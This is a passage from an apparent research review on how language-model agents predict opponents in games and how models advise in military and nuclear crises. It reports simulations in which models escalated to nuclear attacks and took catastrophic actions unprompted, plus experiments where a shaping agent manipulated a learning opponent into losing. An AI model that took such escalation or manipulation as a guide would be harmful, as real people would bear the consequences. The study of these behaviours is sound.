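*Validating Generative Agent-Based Models of Social Norm Enforcement* (2025) tested whether agents punish partly for their reputation. When a later partner could see their choice, 64.8 per cent of agents punished a selfish player, compared with 48.9 per cent when the choice was private. Punishing in public makes sense if it earns the partner's trust, as it does among people. But the agents playing the partner trusted punishers no more than players who had not punished, unless the prompt told them to consider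 the other player's past behaviour. The punishers may have been anticipating how a person would react, which was not how the other agents reacted without that prompt.

Punishment in groups also works differently among models than among people. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026) let agents in a public goods game pay to punish one another. Contributions fell instead of rising, most of all for the models that spent most on punishment. Teo found a similar effect in Qwen 2.5 models, whose final contributions fell by 0.25 to 2.32 tokens when they had the option to punish, while people's rose by about twelve. The models tended to punish the players who had contributed most. Being punished in one round barely affected how much a model punished others in the next, so the models weren't taking revenge.

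An agent that learned how bystanders behave from human experiments could therefore misjudge a group of models like these. It would expect them to punish it for contributing too little, but they are more likely to punish it for contributing a lot.

There is much less evidence on whether agents can foresee a coalition forming against them. *Coalition Formation in LLM Agent Networks* (2026) notes that most studies of language models in games have only two players. Two-player games can't test this ability because a coalition against an agent requires at least two other players.

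## Methods for making agents anticipate better

An agent that misreads its opponent needs a different fix from one that reads its opponent correctly but chooses a bad move. Researchers have tried prompting models to describe their opponents, using algorithms that break the search for a best response into small steps, and training models with rewards for accurate beliefs. Opponent shaping goes further and is meant to change how the opponent plays.

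### Prompts that describe the opponent

The simplest methods add steps to the prompt without changing the model. K-Level Reasoning (Yadong Zhang and colleagues, 2024) prompts a model to work through level-k reasoning one level at a time. *Solving Repeated Games with Large Language Model* (Liu, Zhang and Wen, 2026) reports that GPT-4 could manage two or three levels this way.

The method can fail when players differ. *SOM* (Cao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses a beauty contest in which five players each pick a number and the closest to 80 per cent of the average wins. In an example game from its prompts, the first round averages 28, so the target is 22.4. A player who expects the other four to pick 22.4 in the next round should pick about 17. But the others pick 20, 20, 25 and 35, so 17 would have lost to 20.

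Structured opponent modelling (SOM) tries to learn how opponents decide. It draws a graph with arrows from everything the agent can observe to the opponent's choice. After each round, GPT-4o suggests a belief or aim that could explain the choice, such as the opponent's own estimate of the average. SOM adds this to the graph as an intermediate step, counts how often similar suggestions recur, and keeps the two most frequent. To make a forecast, GPT-4o works through the graph one step at a time, using examples of reasoning that led to correct predictions about the same opponent. The agent then picks its number.

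Cao and colleagues added these parts one at a time and measured the average error in forecasts of each opponent's number.

| Version | Forecast error | Rounds won |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o alone | 43.0% | 4% |
| Graph with direct arrows only | 30.4% | 19% |
| With intermediate steps | 27.1% | 51% |
| Keeping only the most frequent steps | 26.9% | 54% |
| With examples of correct reasoning | 25.3% | 61% |

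The intermediate steps reduced the error by only about three percentage points but more than doubled the wins. Winning depends on predicting the group's average, and errors about individual players can cancel out, so the forecasts may have improved more than the table shows. The extra reasoning may also have helped the agent choose its own number.

Across seven groups of opponents, agents using SOM won 53 per cent of rounds, compared with 45 per cent for K-Level Reasoning and 35 per cent for the next best method. In an auction where players bid for water to stay alive, agents using SOM lasted 7.8 rounds out of ten and those using K-Level Reasoning lasted 7.1. However, SOM uses more tokens. In the number game, it used about 97,000 tokens a game while building its graph and 36,000 once the graph was fixed, compared with 25,000 for K-Level Reasoning.

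A finished graph also helped a weaker model, Llama-3-8B, which won 7 per cent of rounds with step-by-step reasoning and 31 per cent with a graph that GPT-4o had built against the same opponent. Cao and colleagues did not test whether a graph helps against a different kind of opponent, and all the opponents in their main tests were GPT-4o with different prompts. They also acknowledge that the graph's arrows come from observed play and may not show what causes a choice, so forecasts of replies to untried moves could be wrong.

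### Keeping several hypotheses, and acting on them

Liu and colleagues' framework, Reflective Hypothetical Mind, keeps several descriptions of the opponent. GPT-4o proposes descriptions such as "the opponent counters my previous move", and the agent uses each of the three with the highest scores to predict the opponent's next move. It then updates each one's score *V* to *V* + 0.3(*r* − *V*), where *r* is 1 after a correct prediction and −1 after a wrong one. To make its forecast, the agent takes a vote among the predictions from descriptions that score at least 0.7.

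A description that starts at zero needs four correct predictions in a row to gain this trust, which raise its score to 0.30, 0.51, 0.66 and then 0.76. A single miss then lowers it to 0.23, and even a perfect score of 1 would fall to 0.4. This scoring rule suits opponents that follow a strict rule. If an opponent acts partly at random, the agent will stop trusting even an accurate description after every miss.

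An earlier version, Hypothetical Mind, made forecasts but often used them poorly. Liu and colleagues describe a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 10, 6, 2 and 0 against tit-for-tat. The agent defects against a cooperating opponent and earns 10. Tit-for-tat then defects, and the agent keeps defecting for 2 points a round. Over nine rounds this earns 26 points, while steady cooperation would have earned 54. Each defection is the best response to the opponent's move in that round, but the agent ignores how its own move affects the opponent's next one.

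The newer framework adds a review after each round. The agent compares its payoff with what its best alternative would have earned, then decides whether to keep its strategy. In Liu and colleagues' example, the agent returns to cooperation, after which play follows tit-for-tat. Their review formula cannot explain this return because it holds the opponent's move fixed, which always makes defecting look better. The agent probably returned to cooperation because GPT-4o itself reasoned about later rounds.

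GPT-4o played this game well without any framework. It earned more than the full framework did against grim trigger and against two language models with assigned personalities. The framework helped more in rock-paper-scissors and in Colonel Blotto, a game in which players divide troops among battlefields. Its lead in Colonel Blotto grew as players had more troops and therefore more possible ways to divide them. The opponents in these two games all followed simple fixed rules, and Liu and colleagues ran each match-up only five times.

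### Responding to an opponent's average policy

Another group of methods breaks the search for a best response into many small steps. *Fictitious play*, which George Brown proposed in 1951, has each player respond to the average of everything the opponent has done so far:

*a*(*t* + 1) = BR(average of *b*(0), …, *b*(*t*))

Here *a* is the player's policy, *b* is the opponent's, and BR means "best response to", as in level-k reasoning. Suppose an opponent has thrown rock, rock and paper. Against a mix of two-thirds rock and one-third paper, paper earns 2/3 of a point on average, while rock and scissors each lose 1/3, so the player throws paper. A player that responded only to the last throw would choose scissors. If both players keep responding to the average of each other's past throws, the share of each throw in their play approaches one-third, which is the equilibrium.

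*Game of Thoughts* (Kempinski, Gemp and colleagues, 2025) built this loop around Llama-2-70B, an older open model. The model suggests some actions. The algorithm then picks one of the earlier actions at random and prompts the model for a response to it, with the information that the opponent will probably play it. It collects several responses and simulates each one against a sample of earlier actions. The more often a response comes out best, the more often the new strategy uses it. The simulation can therefore discard a bad suggestion, which a prompt alone could not do.

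In one version of the algorithm, the model responds only to the most recent strategy, as in level-k reasoning. In the fictitious-play version, it responds to all earlier strategies, weighted equally. A third version uses a *response oracle*, which finds a good response to an equilibrium mixture of the strategies collected so far and adds it to the collection. Kempinski and colleagues found that, in games including Colonel Blotto and auctions in which every bidder pays, their approach produced strategies that were stronger and harder to exploit than those the model gave when asked directly.

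The same loop can work with strategies written in ordinary language. *Enhancing Decision-Making with Large Language Models through Multi-Agent Fictitious Play* (Shen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gave each side of a game its own agent. Each agent writes a strategy, reads a summary of the other side's strategies so far, and writes a response. After four rounds, each agent's final strategy is a summary of everything it has written. The model therefore only has to reason one level deep in each round, rather than several levels at once.

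Across 13 games and negotiations, strategies produced by fictitious play averaged 0.533 against those of eight other methods. A prompt that asked the same model, Qwen3.5-35B, to reason about the other players scored 0.527, and a single answer scored 0.500. The advantage was larger in a test where another language model spent ten rounds rewriting its own strategy to beat a fixed one. Fictitious play's lowest score there averaged 0.421, compared with 0.369 for the prompt and 0.355 for the single answer. The method seems to do more to make strategies hard to exploit than to help them win.

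It also did worse in some games with no chance or hidden information, such as tic-tac-toe. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, it scored 0.500, while a version that responded only to the opponent's latest strategy scored 0.899 by always defecting. Shen and colleagues reason that defection is the better action whatever the opponent does, but that is true only in a single round. The scoring may explain the result better. The nine methods' scores in this game average 0.49, which suggests it was scored as a contest with a winner and a loser. A player that always defects cannot lose such a contest, even if both players receive low payoffs.

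### Strategies written as code

A strategy can also be a program, which researchers can run thousands of times without calling the model again. In *Code-Space Response Oracles* (2026), Hennes, Li and colleagues start a collection with one program for playing a game. In each of 20 iterations, they play the collected programs against each other, calculate an equilibrium mixture, and ask Gemini 2.5 Pro to write a program that beats that mixture. The prompt contains the opposing programs or descriptions of them. If the new program loses, the model can revise it using the score. The program then joins the collection.

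Hennes and colleagues tested the results in rock-paper-scissors matches of 1,000 throws against the 43 competition programs that Lanctot and colleagues had used. The loop had never trained against these programs.

| Player | Average points a match | Loss to its worst opponent |
|---|---|---|
| Revised code, written after reading rivals' code | 160 | 38 |
| Code improved by evolutionary search | 50 | 25 |
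| Code written without information about rivals | 135 | 614 |
| Neural network trained by reinforcement learning | −109 | 423 |
| Gemma 3 27B choosing every throw | 193 | 67 |

Without information about its rivals, Gemini could write programs that beat most opponents but lost heavily to at least one. Letting Gemini read the rivals' code removed most of that weakness. Evolutionary search, which tests and modifies many programs at once, reduced the worst loss further, but the resulting programs won much less from weak opponents, as strategies close to an equilibrium usually do.

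The best single program averaged 238 points, which would have placed it between second and third in the original competition. It runs 32 predictors at once and gives far more weight to those that have done well recently. It also infers which throw the opponent is probably predicting it will make, then plays the throw that beats the opponent's expected answer. The score somewhat overstates the program's strength, because Hennes and colleagues chose it for its score against the 43 programs.

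One of the 43, copybot, always throws whatever would have beaten the player's last throw, which tests whether the player can recognise an opponent that reacts to it. Four Gemma 3 models, the smallest with only 270 million parameters, each took more than 960 of a possible 1,000 points from it. The models predicted how the written record of throws would continue, and a simple rule then chose the throw that beat the prediction. So beating this kind of copying did not require writing code. The main advantage of code was that it took less computation, since the Gemma models had to make a prediction for every throw.

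In a small version of poker, the best program explicitly calculates how its opponent will respond to a raise. It estimates the chance *p* that the opponent will fold and multiplies the payoffs by the chances:

value of raising = *p* × (gain if the opponent folds) + (1 − *p*) × (average result if the opponent calls)

The conditional forecast *p* directly determines the program's move. The program learns that *p* is close to zero against an opponent that always calls, so it stops bluffing. It bluffs constantly against an opponent that always folds when it can.

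In matches of 100 hands, the programs from evolutionary search won an average of 110 chips from the opponent that always calls, while an equilibrium strategy won 62. The programs lost about 4 chips a match when they played against the equilibrium strategy.

### Training an agent to form beliefs

*EpiAgent* trains a model's own ability to read opponents, which prompts and outside algorithms leave unchanged. The model, Qwen2.5-3B, is small and plays against copies of itself. In the paper's bargaining game, each player has a private target price, a private limit and a patient, balanced or urgent temperament. In its version of poker, a match lasts five hands and each player has one of four betting styles.

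Before each move, the agent writes a belief about the opponent. The reward for that belief is the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the opponent's actual reply, given the belief and the chosen action. Suppose a buyer offers $40 and the seller replies that it won't go below $75. If the model gives this reply a probability of 0.20 from a patient seller and 0.05 from an urgent one, the belief that the seller is patient gets a reward of −1.6 and the belief that it is urgent gets −3.0. The agent never sees the seller's true temperament during training. Training alternates between ten updates that improve beliefs and ten that improve actions.

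The agent predicts replies only during training. When it plays, it chooses an offer without explicitly forecasting and comparing the replies that different offers would bring. Training can still teach it which beliefs tend to predict replies well.

To test how much the beliefs mattered, the researchers replaced them with random ones or with the truth. The opponent was an untrained Qwen model. In bargaining, a player scores 0 for no deal or a deal at its limit, and 1 for a deal at its target. In poker, it scores 1 for a win and −1 for a loss.

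| Belief about the opponent | Buyer | Seller | Poker, first player | Poker, second player |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.009 | 0.406 | 0.091 | 0.049 |
| The agent's own | 0.160 | 0.429 | 0.172 | 0.181 |
| True | 0.197 | 0.506 | 0.195 | 0.232 |

In three of the four roles, the agent's own beliefs gave it 72 to 80 per cent of the gain that true beliefs would have brought. In the seller role, they gave it only 23 per cent.

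The fairest baseline is the same model trained on payoffs alone. Models that were only prompted often made illegal moves in poker and lost 3 points each time, so part of the trained agent's lead over them came from following the rules. Against five kinds of opponent, EpiAgent averaged 0.321 as seller, compared with 0.248 for the model trained on payoffs alone. In poker, the scores for the first player were 0.091 and 0.040. A third version, which wrote down beliefs but was not trained on them, scored only 0.204 and 0.031, so adding a step for beliefs did not help on its own in these roles.

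### Steering how an opponent learns

An agent can also try to change how its opponent plays, rather than only discover it as in all the methods above. This is called *opponent shaping*, and it is possible because an opponent that learns from experience will learn from the agent's moves. *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi, 2025) tested this with two copies of Gemma 2 2B, a small open model.

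Both copies learn by reinforcement learning. The ordinary learner updates after every 20-round game to increase its payoff in that game. The shaper updates only after five games, to increase its total payoff across all of them. It can therefore gain from a move that lowers its payoff now but changes how the opponent plays in the next game. The shaper's prompt includes the last round's moves and a count of how often each outcome has occurred.

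In the prisoner's dilemma, two ordinary learners ended up defecting and earned 1 point a round each. When a shaper played an ordinary learner, the shaper earned 3.96 points a round and its opponent earned 0.10. The shaper first cut its cooperation sharply, then held it steady for a while to keep the opponent cooperating, and finally almost stopped cooperating. Giving an ordinary learner a summary of past outcomes did not have the same effect, so the shaper's advantage came from more than extra information.

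The opponent could have guaranteed itself at least 1 point a round by always defecting, so the result shows how badly a small model can learn as well as how effectively another can steer it. In a game where one player wins by matching the other's choice, the opponent lost 0.99 points a round, although it would have averaged zero by choosing at random.

Shaping can also help both players. In the stag hunt, where both do best by cooperating, two ordinary learners averaged 1.30 points each, while a shaper and its opponent both averaged 3.96. When Garcia Segura and colleagues changed the shaper's payoffs in the prisoner's dilemma so that it preferred mutual cooperation, the opponent's average rose from 1 to 2.86. The shaper used the same method in both versions of the dilemma, so its goal determined whether the opponent gained or lost.

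### Do the gains hold against new opponents?

Training against a narrow set of opponents may teach an agent only their habits. The forecast training on Qwen2.5-7B suggested this, since the model lost much of its accuracy when the prompt no longer described the opponent. EpiAgent has a similar weakness because it learned to recognize patience from copies of itself, and the opponents in its tests used the same base model and the same set of temperaments. A patient person, or another company's model, might bargain differently.

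Garcia Segura and colleagues varied their opponents more deliberately, using ones that initially cooperated about 75, 50 or 25 per cent of the time. The shaper earned at least 3.95 points a round against all three. But the researchers trained a new shaper for each opponent, so these results show that the training method is reliable but don't show whether a trained shaper can do well against an opponent it hasn't trained with.

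Training against oneself doesn't guarantee success against unfamiliar opponents either. The neural network in Hennes and colleagues' experiment trained against a growing collection of its own strategies, yet it lost to the outside programs by an average of 109 points a match. The code that Gemini wrote in a similar loop beat them, which is the best evidence here that a method works on unfamiliar opponents. But rock-paper-scissors competitions are old, and Hennes and colleagues accept that Gemini had probably been trained on text about strategies for the game. A new game with newly written opponents would be a stricter test.

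### Better prediction and exploitation

The second objection is that an agent that predicts others better can also take more from them. In poker this is unavoidable, because one player's winnings are the other's losses. The shaping experiments are more worrying, because both players could have done well in the prisoner's dilemma, but the shaper took nearly everything. Garcia Segura and colleagues warn that agents that train on data from their own interactions could be manipulated this way, even by an opponent that knows nothing about how they work.

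Better prediction did not have this effect in bargaining. In *EpiAgent*'s results, a buyer trained to form beliefs earned more from all five kinds of seller than a buyer trained on payoffs alone, and four of the five sellers also earned more from dealing with it. For example, the untrained seller scored 0.227 with the belief-trained buyer and 0.175 with the other. Some of the differences are small, but they suggest that a buyer with a better idea of the seller's limits can find deals that a less perceptive one would miss, and both sides earn nothing when a negotiation fails.

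Some of these methods can also protect an agent. Fictitious play searches for weaknesses an adversary would exploit and revises the strategy before one does. A model whose weights stay fixed during use cannot be shaped in the way Garcia Segura and colleagues describe, but an opponent can still learn and exploit patterns in its behavior.

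## What models advise in military and diplomatic crises

Most tests of language models as crisis advisers end when the model recommends an option to a human. Unlike in simulations where the model plays a country, the adversary never responds, so these tests cannot show whether the advice would have worked.

An adviser still has to anticipate the adversary's response. In the encroachment game, A should encroach only if the chance of retaliation is below 0.4. An adviser could recommend encroaching because it put that chance at 0.1, or because it did not consider B at all.

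Models are also more likely to influence a nuclear crisis by advising officials than by acting on their own. Jensen and colleagues note that seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said humans will keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, accept that human oversight may make an adviser safer than an agent that acts alone. But they warn that officials may come to carry out the adviser's proposals with little thought, which would leave the model in charge in practice.

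Some military software may forecast the adversary's response as well. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) describes Thunderforge, a US defence project to build a system that drafts military plans and then tests them in automated wargames. If a language model plays the adversary in those wargames, the value of the advice depends on how realistically the model responds.

### Eight countries led by models

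In a January 2024 experiment by Rivera and colleagues, eight agents running the same model each led a fictional country for 14 simulated days. Some countries wanted to change the world order and others wanted to preserve it. Each day, every agent wrote private reasoning and then chose up to three actions from a list that ranged from trade agreements to nuclear attack. Agents could also send messages. GPT-3.5 summarised the consequences, which the agents saw the next day. The researchers ran ten simulations per model from each of three starting points: a neutral one, an invasion and a cyberattack.

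Each action received a score: −2 for de-escalation, 0 for ordinary diplomacy, 4 for posturing, 12 for non-violent escalation, 28 for violence and 60 for nuclear attack. A country's daily escalation score was the sum of the scores for its actions that day. These are the results from the neutral starting point.

| Model | Violent actions | Nuclear actions | Average escalation score |
|---|---|---|---|
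| GPT-4 | 0% | 0% | 9.8 |
| GPT-3.5 | 2.0% | 0.21% | 20.9 |
| Claude 2.0 | 0.03% | 0% | 4.8 |
| Llama 2 Chat | 2.6% | 0.20% | 4.4 |
| GPT-4 Base | 5.7% | 7.1% | 19.1 |

GPT-3.5's small share of nuclear actions amounts to more than one per simulation, because the eight countries together took nearly 600 actions each time. Its average score also rose from 10 to 26 over the two weeks, sometimes increasing by more than half in a day. GPT-4 Base justified one nuclear attack with the words "We have it! Let's use it," but it had no training in following instructions or avoiding harm, and companies would not normally deploy it.

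Rivera and colleagues scored how severe the agents' actions were, but not whether the agents had foreseen the responses. One extract suggests poor foresight. GPT-3.5, leading a country called Red, launched a full nuclear attack on Purple, which had acquired nuclear weapons. In the published part of its reasoning, GPT-3.5 predicted that the attack would remove the threat and make Red dominant, and didn't mention retaliation. Other escalation is harder to interpret. All the models built up their armed forces, but they may have had good reason to if they expected their neighbours to arm, as the neighbours did in these simulations.

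Xu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Nuclear Deployed*, tested twelve later models in 14,400 simulations. They found that agents could take catastrophic actions without being told to, and that models with stronger reasoning were often more likely to take them. However, the agent mostly received bad news from a simulator and did not face an adversary that reasoned about its moves, so the result doesn't show that models with stronger reasoning are worse at predicting opponents.

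### Models and experts in the same crisis

Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024), in *Human vs. Machine*, compared models with national-security experts. They recruited 214 people with backgrounds in academia, intelligence, the armed forces or government, and divided them into 48 teams. Each team advised the US President in a simulated standoff near Taiwan, where Chinese militia boats were manoeuvring dangerously close to an American carrier group. The teams recommended when the ships could fire and whether to use a new AI-controlled defence system. The President wanted, in order of priority, to protect American personnel, limit damage to the ships and avoid escalation.

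By the second half of the game, the President had used the new system regardless of the team's recommendation, and it had killed Chinese militia members. Some teams read that China was calling for calm, while others read that it was moving to control the sea and air around Taiwan. Each team then recommended a response.

GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o went through the same crisis. In each game, one model wrote the discussion of a whole six-person team and then its recommendations. The researchers ran 80 games for each set-up. The second half followed the same script whatever a team had advised, so a team gained nothing by predicting China's behaviour correctly. The experiment measures how closely the models resembled the experts, who may have misjudged China themselves.

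The teams could choose from 21 actions over the two halves. GPT-3.5 chose 16 of them about as often as the experts did, compared with 10 for GPT-4 and 9 for GPT-4o. All three models were more likely than the experts to recommend holding fire unless fired upon. GPT-4 and GPT-4o were also more willing to let the new system pick targets, as long as a human decided whether to fire. GPT-3.5 was the most aggressive of the three. Adding the President's priorities to its briefing made it 17 percentage points more likely to recommend firing at the Chinese boats, although one of those priorities was to avoid escalation.

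*LLMs as Strategic Actors* (2026), a newer comparison of people and models, finds that even their vocabulary overlaps. People, ChatGPT, Qwen and Grok all often wrote about surveillance, intelligence and the Arctic when proposing security measures. But advisers can recommend the same action while expecting different responses from an adversary.

In the Taiwan game, the briefing's description of China's intentions changed the advice of the experts and of all three models, so the models took some account of the adversary. But because the briefing stated those intentions, the models did not have to infer them from past moves, which was the harder task in the hide-and-seek experiment.

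The models were much less sensitive to what their own team members were like. Lamparth and colleagues gave each simulated player an age, a gender and a professional background. Changing the mix made no significant difference to the advice, and neither did describing every member of a team as a strict pacifist or every member as an aggressive sociopath. The simulated discussions had what the researchers call a "farcical harmony". Players made short statements, mostly one each, and rarely disagreed, even when the prompt told the model that they should.

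This matters for software that tests a plan by having a model play the adversary. A cautious leader and a reckless one may respond very differently to the same blockade, and a model that plays both the same way would give planners false confidence. The problem may also affect newer models, since each model in Payne's nuclear crises behaved much the same whichever leader's personality it was given. However, Lamparth and colleagues tested models as advisers to the President rather than as a simulated enemy. The long briefing, with its official roles and presidential priorities, may have outweighed a short description of personality.

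The experts' advice varied more from one half of the game to the next. Among those whose first recommendation was aggressive, 94 per cent were aggressive again, compared with 65 per cent of those who first recommended de-escalation. The figures for GPT-4o were 100 and 86 per cent. But the measure exaggerates aggression in the second half, because it counts every option except diplomacy and economic incentives as aggressive. A team that chose to deter, defend, gather foreign intelligence and pursue diplomacy would be counted as making three aggressive choices and one de-escalatory one.

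### When the same question gets different advice

When models choose from a menu of options, their advice can vary more than their choices show. In *Measuring Free-Form Decision-Making Inconsistency of Language Models in Military Crisis Simulations*, Shrivastava, Hullman and Lamparth (2024) adapted the Taiwan game so that models wrote their recommendations in their own words. They collected 20 answers to the same prompt, compared every pair, and repeated this 20 times for each of five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

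A separate language model scored how much two answers differed in meaning, from 0 for identical texts to about 1 for unrelated ones. To calibrate the scale, the researchers altered other texts in known ways. Replacing words with synonyms gave an average score of 0.08, rearranging sentences gave 0.17, and changing the meaning while keeping the wording similar gave 0.37. They treated scores of 0.25 or higher as real differences in content.

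All five models' advice differed in substance from one run to the next. GPT-4's advice varied most, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's and GPT-4o mini's varied least. Advice varied less in the second half of the game, when the models were responding to a specific incident. Rewording the prompt without changing its meaning also changed the advice. For most of the models, rewording the prompt with the randomness in their answers set to zero could still change the advice more than asking the same question again.

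A model's advice can be more or less consistent than its forecasts. Suppose an adviser in the encroachment game estimates the chance of retaliation at 0.35 in one run and 0.45 in the next. Encroaching is worth 0.5 points on average under the first estimate and −0.5 under the second, so a small change in the forecast reverses the recommendation. If the estimates were 0.6 and 0.9, the forecast would change three times as much, but the adviser would recommend holding both times. The text score also can't distinguish two opposite plans from two sensible plans that emphasise different things.

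### The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark

Jensen and colleagues' Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark is the largest test of models as advisers. Each model plays an adviser on nuclear decision-making, reads a description of a situation and recommends one action with a short explanation. Experts in international relations wrote the 151 scenarios. Jensen and colleagues then varied which country the model was advising and added sentences that framed the situation, which produced 9,514 prompts. They ran each prompt five times on each of eight models, for about 380,000 responses.

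The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a think tank in Washington, and the company Scale AI built the benchmark together. Scale has a direct interest in the subject, since Drinkall lists it as a partner in Thunderforge and as the maker of Defense Llama, a version of Meta's Llama 3 for military planning and analysis of adversaries. The findings aren't favourable to such products, and the team has published its scenarios and responses for others to check. But the eight models tested don't include any of Scale's defence products, so the results don't show how well those perform.

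Seventy-six of the scenarios concern escalation. In each, the model can recommend no escalation, a threat or use of conventional force, or a threat or use of nuclear force. Baidu's ERNIE 4.5 chose a nuclear option least often, in 8 per cent of responses, and Zhipu's GLM-4.7 most often, in 23 per cent. Most of these responses recommended a threat rather than the use of nuclear weapons. Claude Sonnet 4.5 never recommended nuclear use. Gemini 3.1 Pro recommended it most often, in 1.9 per cent of responses, but it also recommended no escalation most often, in 58 per cent.

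The other 75 scenarios show that a model's restraint in a crisis doesn't carry over to other nuclear questions. Claude was among the least forceful models in the escalation scenarios, but it declined to join arms-control agreements more often than five of the other seven models. GLM and Gemini declined about 70 per cent of the time. When a country was considering building its own nuclear weapons, every model advised against it in at least 99 per cent of responses.

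In a third group of 25 scenarios, models decided how strongly to intervene against another country's nuclear programme, and every model usually chose the middle option. The paper's worked example for this group labels a military operation "no intervention" and doing nothing "high intervention". If the scoring contained the same mistake, it would distort these results.

Models often changed their advice when the researchers asked the same question again. The table covers the escalation prompts.

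| Model | All five answers agree | Answers include both nuclear and non-nuclear options |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 72% | 13% |
| ERNIE 4.5 | 49% | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 47% | 17% |
| GPT-5.2 | 47% | 21% |
| Qwen3 | 37% | 27% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 36% | 20% |
| GLM-4.7 | 31% | 34% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 25% | 42% |
| All models | 43% | 24% |

The overall figure of 43 per cent makes the models look more erratic than they are, because a model that gave its usual answer 85 per cent of the time would give it all five times on only 44 per cent of prompts. But the inconsistency is concentrated in some prompts, and on a third of the prompts no more than three of the five answers agreed. DeepSeek's nuclear recommendations were especially unstable, as 78 per cent of them came from prompts where it also gave non-nuclear answers.

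The researchers shuffled the options each time, and the order explains some of the disagreement in other domains. In arms control, Llama picked whichever option came second 65 per cent of the time, but position made little difference in escalation.

### How advice changed with the country and the framing

The models' advice also depended on which country they were advising. On average, the eight models chose nuclear options 31 per cent of the time for North Korea, 20 per cent for Pakistan and 10 per cent for the United States, which had the lowest rate. Seven of the eight chose nuclear options most often for North Korea, while Claude chose them most often for France and Pakistan.

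This could be prejudice or sound strategy. A country with weak conventional forces may have little besides nuclear weapons to threaten with, and Pakistan does threaten early nuclear use to deter a conventional attack. In a small sample of responses that the researchers read closely, a quarter of those advising China mentioned its policy of not using nuclear weapons first.

However, comparing the advice given to different countries reveals little about whether models anticipate how an adversary will respond. A more informative comparison would keep the advised country the same and change the adversary, since a threat that might deter one government could provoke another. Researchers could start with the published responses, since some scenarios name an adversary.

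The framing sentences had smaller effects. One version of each escalation prompt added that the situation threatened the country's survival and that some people favoured a strategic nuclear strike, meaning a large one. This raised the nuclear share by 8.3 percentage points for DeepSeek, 4.2 for GPT-5.2 and 4.1 for GLM. A version that mentioned a smaller, tactical strike had a significant effect only on DeepSeek, at 5.4 points. A threat to survival is a good reason to reconsider what the adversary wants and how far it will go, but some officials' support for a nuclear strike reveals nothing about the adversary. The two sentences were always added together, so the results can't show which one the models responded to.

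Other studies have found that wording affects models' choices but that the models rarely escalate. In *An analysis of AI Decision under Risk* (2025), models took more risks when the prompt described a geopolitical choice in terms of losses instead of gains. They tended to match the other side's move when facing losses and to negotiate when facing gains, but they chose to escalate only once in more than 700 decisions. How often a model escalates evidently depends heavily on the scenarios and options it receives.

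### What a recommendation reveals about the forecast behind it

In one of the benchmark's examples, Chinese conventional strikes have destroyed half of the American nuclear arsenal. Gemini recommended threatening nuclear retaliation if the strikes continued, on the grounds that this would "compel China to cease its strikes". It rejected an immediate nuclear attack because that could lead to an uncontrollable nuclear exchange. Both reasons are plausible forecasts of what each move would lead to, but the scenario ends with the recommendation, so the benchmark can't show whether they are correct.

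The options in that example also state some possible effects of the moves, so the model doesn't have to predict them. One option is to threaten more conventional strikes "to dissuade further targeting" of nuclear forces. The option not to escalate includes a warning that escalation could lead to further losses. A model could write a sensible explanation by repeating these phrases.

Asking a model for advice once, without showing it the adversary's response, therefore measures its inclination to escalate rather than its foresight. A model might recommend a nuclear threat because it predicts that the adversary will back down, but that prediction could be right or wrong. In Payne's games, an adviser that expected a quick retreat would usually have been wrong. Cautious advice is just as ambiguous, because a model that always recommends restraint may correctly predict how crises escalate, or it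 may have learned to avoid anything violent.

Models respond to expected reactions when the prompt states them. *The Prompt War* (2025) varied the likely consequences of a military intervention and measured how much each changed the models' support for it. Public support at home and the chance of victory mattered most. Among the costs, international condemnation mattered most for every model but Claude 3.5 Sonnet. This shows that models can weigh the reactions of third parties, but they did not have to predict those reactions themselves.

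The fixed menus also exclude some of the advice that depends most on anticipation. Jensen and colleagues repeated a sample of their prompts with "None of the above" as an extra option. Models chose it in 14 of 24 arms-control responses and each time proposed conditional cooperation. In other domains, some models proposed diplomacy with a more forceful fallback. Such plans specify what to do depending on how the other side responds, so they would give researchers much more to check than a single multiple-choice letter.

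No published study appears to have asked models, as advisers, to predict how the adversary would respond to each option and then scored the predictions. Payne scored only players' forecasts of the opponent's current move. Imanov, Yilmaz and Kulali (2026), in *Strategic Doctrine Language Models (sdLM)*, report that their military planning system reached 73.2 per cent accuracy in geopolitical prediction. That result would not show that its forecasts of how an adversary would respond to each option are good enough for advising in a crisis.

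## How errors about an adversary lead to bad advice, and how to test for them

An adviser that misjudges the chance of retaliation can give bad advice even if its arithmetic is correct. Suppose a move gains 10 if the adversary does nothing and loses 30 if the adversary retaliates. If *p* is the chance of retaliation, the move's average value is 10(1 − *p*) − 30*p* = 10 − 40*p*, which is positive only when *p* is below 25 per cent. An adviser that estimates *p* at 10 per cent values the move at +6 and recommends it. But if making the move raises the chance of retaliation to 40 per cent, its average value is actually −6.

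The 10 per cent figure may even be accurate. Suppose the adversary struck in six of the last 60 months. The client made a move of this kind in 15 of those months, and all six strikes followed such a move. The adversary struck in 10 per cent of all months but after 40 per cent of the moves. The adviser used the overall rate when it needed a forecast conditional on the move.

Even the right statistic leaves a lot of doubt here. Strikes after 6 of 15 moves are compatible with a true chance of anywhere from about 16 to 68 per cent, a range that includes the break-even point of 25 per cent. A good adviser would tell the client that the decision depends on the chance of a strike, which is still very uncertain.

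The opposite error is harder to notice. If an adviser puts the chance at 40 per cent when it is really 10, it will tell the client to hold, which gives up 6 points on average. Like Fudenberg and Levine's overcautious policy maker, the client never discovers the mistake.

### Where the wrong number comes from

One error is to assume that the adversary will behave the same way whatever you do. The agent in Liu and colleagues' example made this error when it kept defecting against tit-for-tat. However, that agent was playing for itself rather than advising someone, and nobody has measured how often advisers make the same error.

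An adviser may also project its own reasoning onto the adversary. If it thinks retaliation is not worth the losses, it may assume that the adversary agrees, when the adversary cares more about its reputation than about the losses. So far, this worry rests mostly on argument, with little experimental support. Payne's main example is GPT-5.2 attributing Claude's broken signals to poor self-calibration. Most of the models in Kim's beauty contest, however, changed their guesses when the prompt told them who they were playing, so they did not assume that everyone reasons alike.

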